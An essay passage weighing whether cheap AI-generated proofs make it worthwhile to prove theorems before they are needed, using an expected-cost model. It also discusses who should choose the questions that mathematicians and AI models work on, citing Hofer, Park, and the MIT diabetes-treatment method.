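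| | Slow, expensive proof | Fast, cheaper proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of need (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly benefit (B) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Delay avoided (T) | 10 years | 0.1 years |
| Cost later (L) and now (C) | $5 million each | $0.5 million each |
| Expected cost of waiting | $10.05 million | $0.105 million |
| Better choice | Prove it now | Wait |

Most of the difference comes from the delay. In the first case, proving the theorem now is worthwhile if the delay would be longer than about five years. People will expect short delays and prefer to wait if they think of Cormack, who worked out the mathematics of CT for himself, but will expect long delays if they think of the geometry that Einstein needed.

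Nelson would object to estimating p. He came to believe that economists were wrong to treat the uncertainty of research as a known set of odds, because people often fail even to imagine what later happens. The objection is serious, but the funder doesn't need an exact figure. In the first case it only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.5 percent, which it does implicitly whenever it accepts or refuses a proposal.

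The formula also leaves out when the theorem will be needed. If the need in the first case is 50 years away and the funder discounts future benefits by 3 percent a year, the expected cost of waiting falls from $10.05 million to about $2.3 million, and waiting becomes the better choice. The formula assumes, too, that whoever needs the theorem will find it. Cormack looked for Radon's result but did not find it. If the chance of finding the theorem were only 40 percent, proving it now would save about $4 million on average, which is less than it costs.

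The formula counts only needs that would arise anyway. Its most important omission is that knowing a result can lead someone to a use that nobody was looking for, which favours proving the theorem now. Shannon, for example, might never have thought of writing circuits as formulas if he had not already learned Boole's algebra. The value of such uses is the hardest number to estimate, but suppose that knowing the theorem in the second case has one chance in 1,000 of leading to one worth $400 million. That adds $0.4 million to the expected benefit of proving it now, for a total of $0.505 million, just enough to justify the cost.

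### What cheap proofs change

AI lowers the cost of a proof, which strengthens the case for proving a theorem before anyone needs it, but it also shortens the delay in getting one, which weakens that case. Suppose a model can prove a theorem for $1,000, the upper end of Leech and colleagues' rough estimate for OpenAI's October results. If waiting would still cause a delay of 0.1 years, proving the theorem now is worthwhile whenever the chance of need is above about 0.01 percent. If the model could produce the proof within a day of a request, the chance would have to be above about 0.4 percent. Stockpiling can therefore still make sense for theorems that have a fair chance of being needed, while the others can more safely be left until later.

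But the cost of understanding a proof hasn't fallen nearly as much. Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance, which makes checking and digesting them the bottleneck. If an expert had to spend $30,000 worth of time on each proof, a proof would be justified only if the chance of needing it were at least about one in 300, rather than one in 10,000. A library could store proofs for people to study later, but people can't find new uses for a proof they haven't read, although another model might be able to.

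There are infinitely many possible theorems, so a model that proved them indiscriminately would produce mostly useless ones. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) warns that making proofs easier to produce could flood the literature with uninteresting results, particularly if companies treat the number of proofs as a target.

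Theorems may also be the wrong thing to accumulate for later use. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematics, and human understanding as its real product. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares Niels Abel and Évariste Galois, who both worked on equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's original proof that no general formula solves these equations, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. The later uses of group theory, including those that Flexner admired, came from the concept of a group rather than from the answer to the original question.

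AI's successes in mathematics are some evidence that a stock of methods is valuable. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) observes, as Xie did, that many of these successes came from applying known techniques. Mathematicians had often developed those techniques for other purposes.

### Who should choose the questions?

AI companies and the mathematicians who use their models now choose most of the questions. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and these records were heavily concentrated in a few fields. These were broadly the fields where mathematicians had already taken up AI most actively, not necessarily those where practical need was greatest. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) argues that the success of theorem-proving models is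 crowding out other tools, such as the solvers for logic problems like 3-SAT that engineers already use to check chip designs.

In October 2026 several mathematicians argued for keeping people in charge without requiring their work to be useful. Hofer (2026), in *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape*, wants mathematicians to help choose the questions because computing, energy and the time to understand a proof are limited. He welcomes questions from biology, engineering and medicine, but thinks no measure of immediate usefulness should decide the future of pure mathematics. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) treats clarity and understanding as the goal, and argues that the value of AI proofs depends on what mathematicians do with them.

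Hofer recalls that in 2002 he and four colleagues asked the NSF to support symplectic dynamics, a new field combining two branches of mathematics that had grown out of the study of motion. The NSF refused because it considered the proposal too speculative. The field is now well established, and the reviewers who doubted it were apparently wrong. But it developed without the grant, so the refusal may have done little harm, and Hofer measures the field's success by theorems, not by practical uses.

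Hofer's other example is about finding uses. He asked a model that had his notes on how he thinks whether his theory of spaces with varying dimension could be useful in AI. The model directed him to a 2026 paper he hadn't known about, which uses the theory to design neural networks and tests them in small experiments. Any mathematician could ask a model the same question about their own theorems in a few minutes.

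Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, defends undirected work most strongly. Park concedes that a typical pure theorem will almost certainly never be used to build a bridge or cure a disease, but argues for funding pure mathematicians because they maintain habits of careful reasoning that also reach physicists and engineers. Training a pure mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, so a country that lets its mathematics departments shrink can't rebuild them in an emergency. Park's example is West Virginia University, which voted in 2023 to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics. Park also claims that directing mathematicians towards useful problems would make their work shallower, but offers little evidence, and Shannon's work is an obvious counterexample.

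The opposing argument is that AI should be aimed at problems that engineers, doctors and officials already have. If an attempt costs $1,000 and one in eleven succeeds, as with OpenAI's open problems, a solution has to be worth only about $11,000 to cover all the attempts. The people with the problem can also estimate in advance what a solution would be worth to them, which nobody can do for a typical theorem. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that mathematics would justify its support by helping scientists and engineers use AI to design better systems, though it does not call for abandoning pure mathematics.

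Thron and Ali had already urged mathematicians in 2019 to do more work with social benefits, though not with AI in mind. One of their examples is a method for choosing diabetes treatments, which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues at MIT developed from the records of 11,000 patients. For each of 13 treatments, a computer finds the 30 patients who received it and were most similar to the new patient, and averages their results. It then recommends the treatment with the best average. This needs a good definition of "similar" and a lot of data, but no new theorem. Many practical problems are probably like this, so a model that excels at proving theorems may not be what people with those problems need most.

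Research aimed at stated needs would still miss uses that nobody has thought to ask for and needs that don't exist yet. But companies can redirect computing time within days, so they can quickly correct a mistake in choosing a model's questions. That is a good reason to spend much of that time on problems people already have, and to let those people help choose them. A mistake about whom to train could take fifteen years to correct, so Park's argument is much stronger for mathematicians than for machines. Two of Park's proposals would also help connect theorems with uses: paying mathematicians to study machine-made proofs and explain the ideas in them, and placing pure mathematicians alongside doctors, neuroscientists and engineers.
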